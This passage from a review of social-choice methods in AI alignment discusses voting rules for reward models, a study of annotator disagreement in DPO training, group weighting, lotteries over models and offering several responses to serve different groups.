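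The researchers tested the losses on simulated choices among five, seven or nine options, with an unconstrained score for each option. When they mixed hidden groups with different utilities, standard training often failed to choose the Condorcet winner, while the Kemeny loss always chose it. This supports the claim that the loss affects whose preference prevails, but it does not show that the new losses serve people better, because the tests measured agreement with majority-based rules. The simulated groups had known utilities, so the researchers could also have compared average utility.

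Standard training also ended up far from the Kemeny ranking when the choices came from a single consistent set of utilities. This is puzzling because Borda and Kemeny give the same ranking in that case if people choose an option more often the larger its lead in utility. Sampling error or incomplete training may explain the difference better than the voting rule does.

### A jury of reward models

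*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) keeps people's preferences separate until a final vote. The method learns a few shared scoring functions and represents each person by a set of weights on them. For each prompt, the language model writes several candidate responses, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks one. As values change, the developer can add new jurors by fitting only their weights.

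Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-chosen weights on six moral values such as care, equality and authority. Juries of 30 voted on responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman drew 200 random juries for each case and compared plurality, Borda, instant-runoff voting and Copeland. When all the jurors came from one century, the response picked most often was the same under all four rules in seven of nine cases. When the jurors came from all three centuries, the four rules agreed on only one of three questions.

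On the other two questions, plurality and instant-runoff voting usually picked the 16th-century jury's favourite, while Borda and Copeland usually picked the 20th-century jury's. The 16th-century jurors agreed among themselves far more than the other jurors did, which probably concentrated their first-place votes on one response. The most frequent winner on these questions won in only 41–80% of the random juries, so the outcome depended on the choice of jurors as well as the rule.

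Freedman preferred instant-runoff voting because adding an exact copy of a response cannot change the result, and language models often produce similar responses. But the jury discards most information about intensity. For example, multiplying all of a juror's weights by ten leaves that juror's ranking unchanged. In the two-group example, all four rules would pick x, even though the jurors' reward models contain the scores that favour y.

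### Keeping or removing disagreement before training

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on real people's judgements. They asked 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany to each rate five responses to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

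The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO, handling disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o mini scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The most common rating for each response | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each response | −0.146 |
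| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

The amount of data explains at least part of this pattern. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 responses, and raters were unanimous on only about 260 of those responses. Comparing averages with majority votes is fairer, because both methods leave one label per response. Averaging did better, which fits the idea that strength of judgement is useful information. But when three people chose three different points on the scale, no rating was the most common, and the researchers broke the tie at random. This may be why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating.

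Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales, by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original ratings, and the two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it too had less data.

The choice of annotators had smaller effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. These scores reflect GPT-4o mini's standards, so they don't show which model each group would prefer. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a method balances groups fairly, since a model could become less toxic while serving one group badly.

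### Group weights and anonymity

Weighting groups by their size counts everyone equally. If groups A and B had equal weight instead, each member of B would count 2.3 times as much as each member of A. This violates Maskin's anonymity axiom if the groups have fixed membership, such as women and men, because the result could change if a woman and a man swapped rankings.

A method that infers groups from people's preferences can satisfy anonymity, because two people who exchange preferences also exchange groups. But a person's influence can depend on how many others share their views. If groups are weighted equally, people in smaller groups have more influence. Gendler's non-Borda rule for three options also makes influence depend on the number of people who share a view, but it gives more weight to people in larger camps.

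Inferring groups with software creates other problems. If the software split group A into two groups with identical scores, equal weighting would raise A's total influence from a half to two thirds. Such a split would not affect max-min, but max-min gives tiny groups great power. If 1% of annotators formed a third group that scored y at 0, every response would have a lowest score of 0, and y would lose its advantage. Those annotators might have a serious objection to y or might have clicked carelessly.

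Weighting groups by size also requires choosing between their shares of annotators and their shares of users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling labels from unrepresentative contractors does not yield society's preferences. If group B made up 30% of annotators but only 10% of users, response x would be best on average for the users, but y would be best on average for the annotators.

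*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) deals with this uncertainty by choosing a lottery over language models that performs well across a range of possible group weights. On LMArena leaderboard votes held back for testing, widening this range raised the win rate in the worst-served group and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. The groups were categories of prompt, such as different languages. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly chosen groups favoured opposite models 42–47% of the time.

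### When several answers are better than one

If a chatbot can tell which group a user belongs to, it can give x to group A and z to group B. Everyone then gets a response worth 10, compared with an average of 7.5 from y. The developer also no longer needs to know how strongly anyone feels, because everyone gets their first choice.

A chatbot that cannot tell which group a user belongs to can offer several responses and let the user choose. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* calls the resulting average utility top-choice welfare. In this example, offering x and z gives a top-choice welfare of 10, compared with 9.3 for y and z and 8.2 for x and y. The best pair therefore leaves out y, even though y is the best single response. Sometimes one response can serve both groups, as when a chatbot explains that Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

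Separate models become impractical when groups overlap. Ten characteristics that each user either has or lacks produce up to 1,024 combinations, many with little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead learn a lottery over responses for each group and combine the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to. They prove that, with enough data, no single lottery would beat the combined lotteries by a substantial margin within any group. The amount of data required grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

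In their coffee test, this method reduced distortion in the worst-served group to 1.08, from 1.28 with Nash learning. In theory, it gives nearly the best possible result for a group whose members share a favourite, but members of a demographic group may be far from sharing one. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 complete agreement.

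Some decisions also require a single answer. An online forum needs one moderation policy for all its members, however much they disagree. And when a user asks for help harming someone, giving the response they prefer ignores the person it would hurt.
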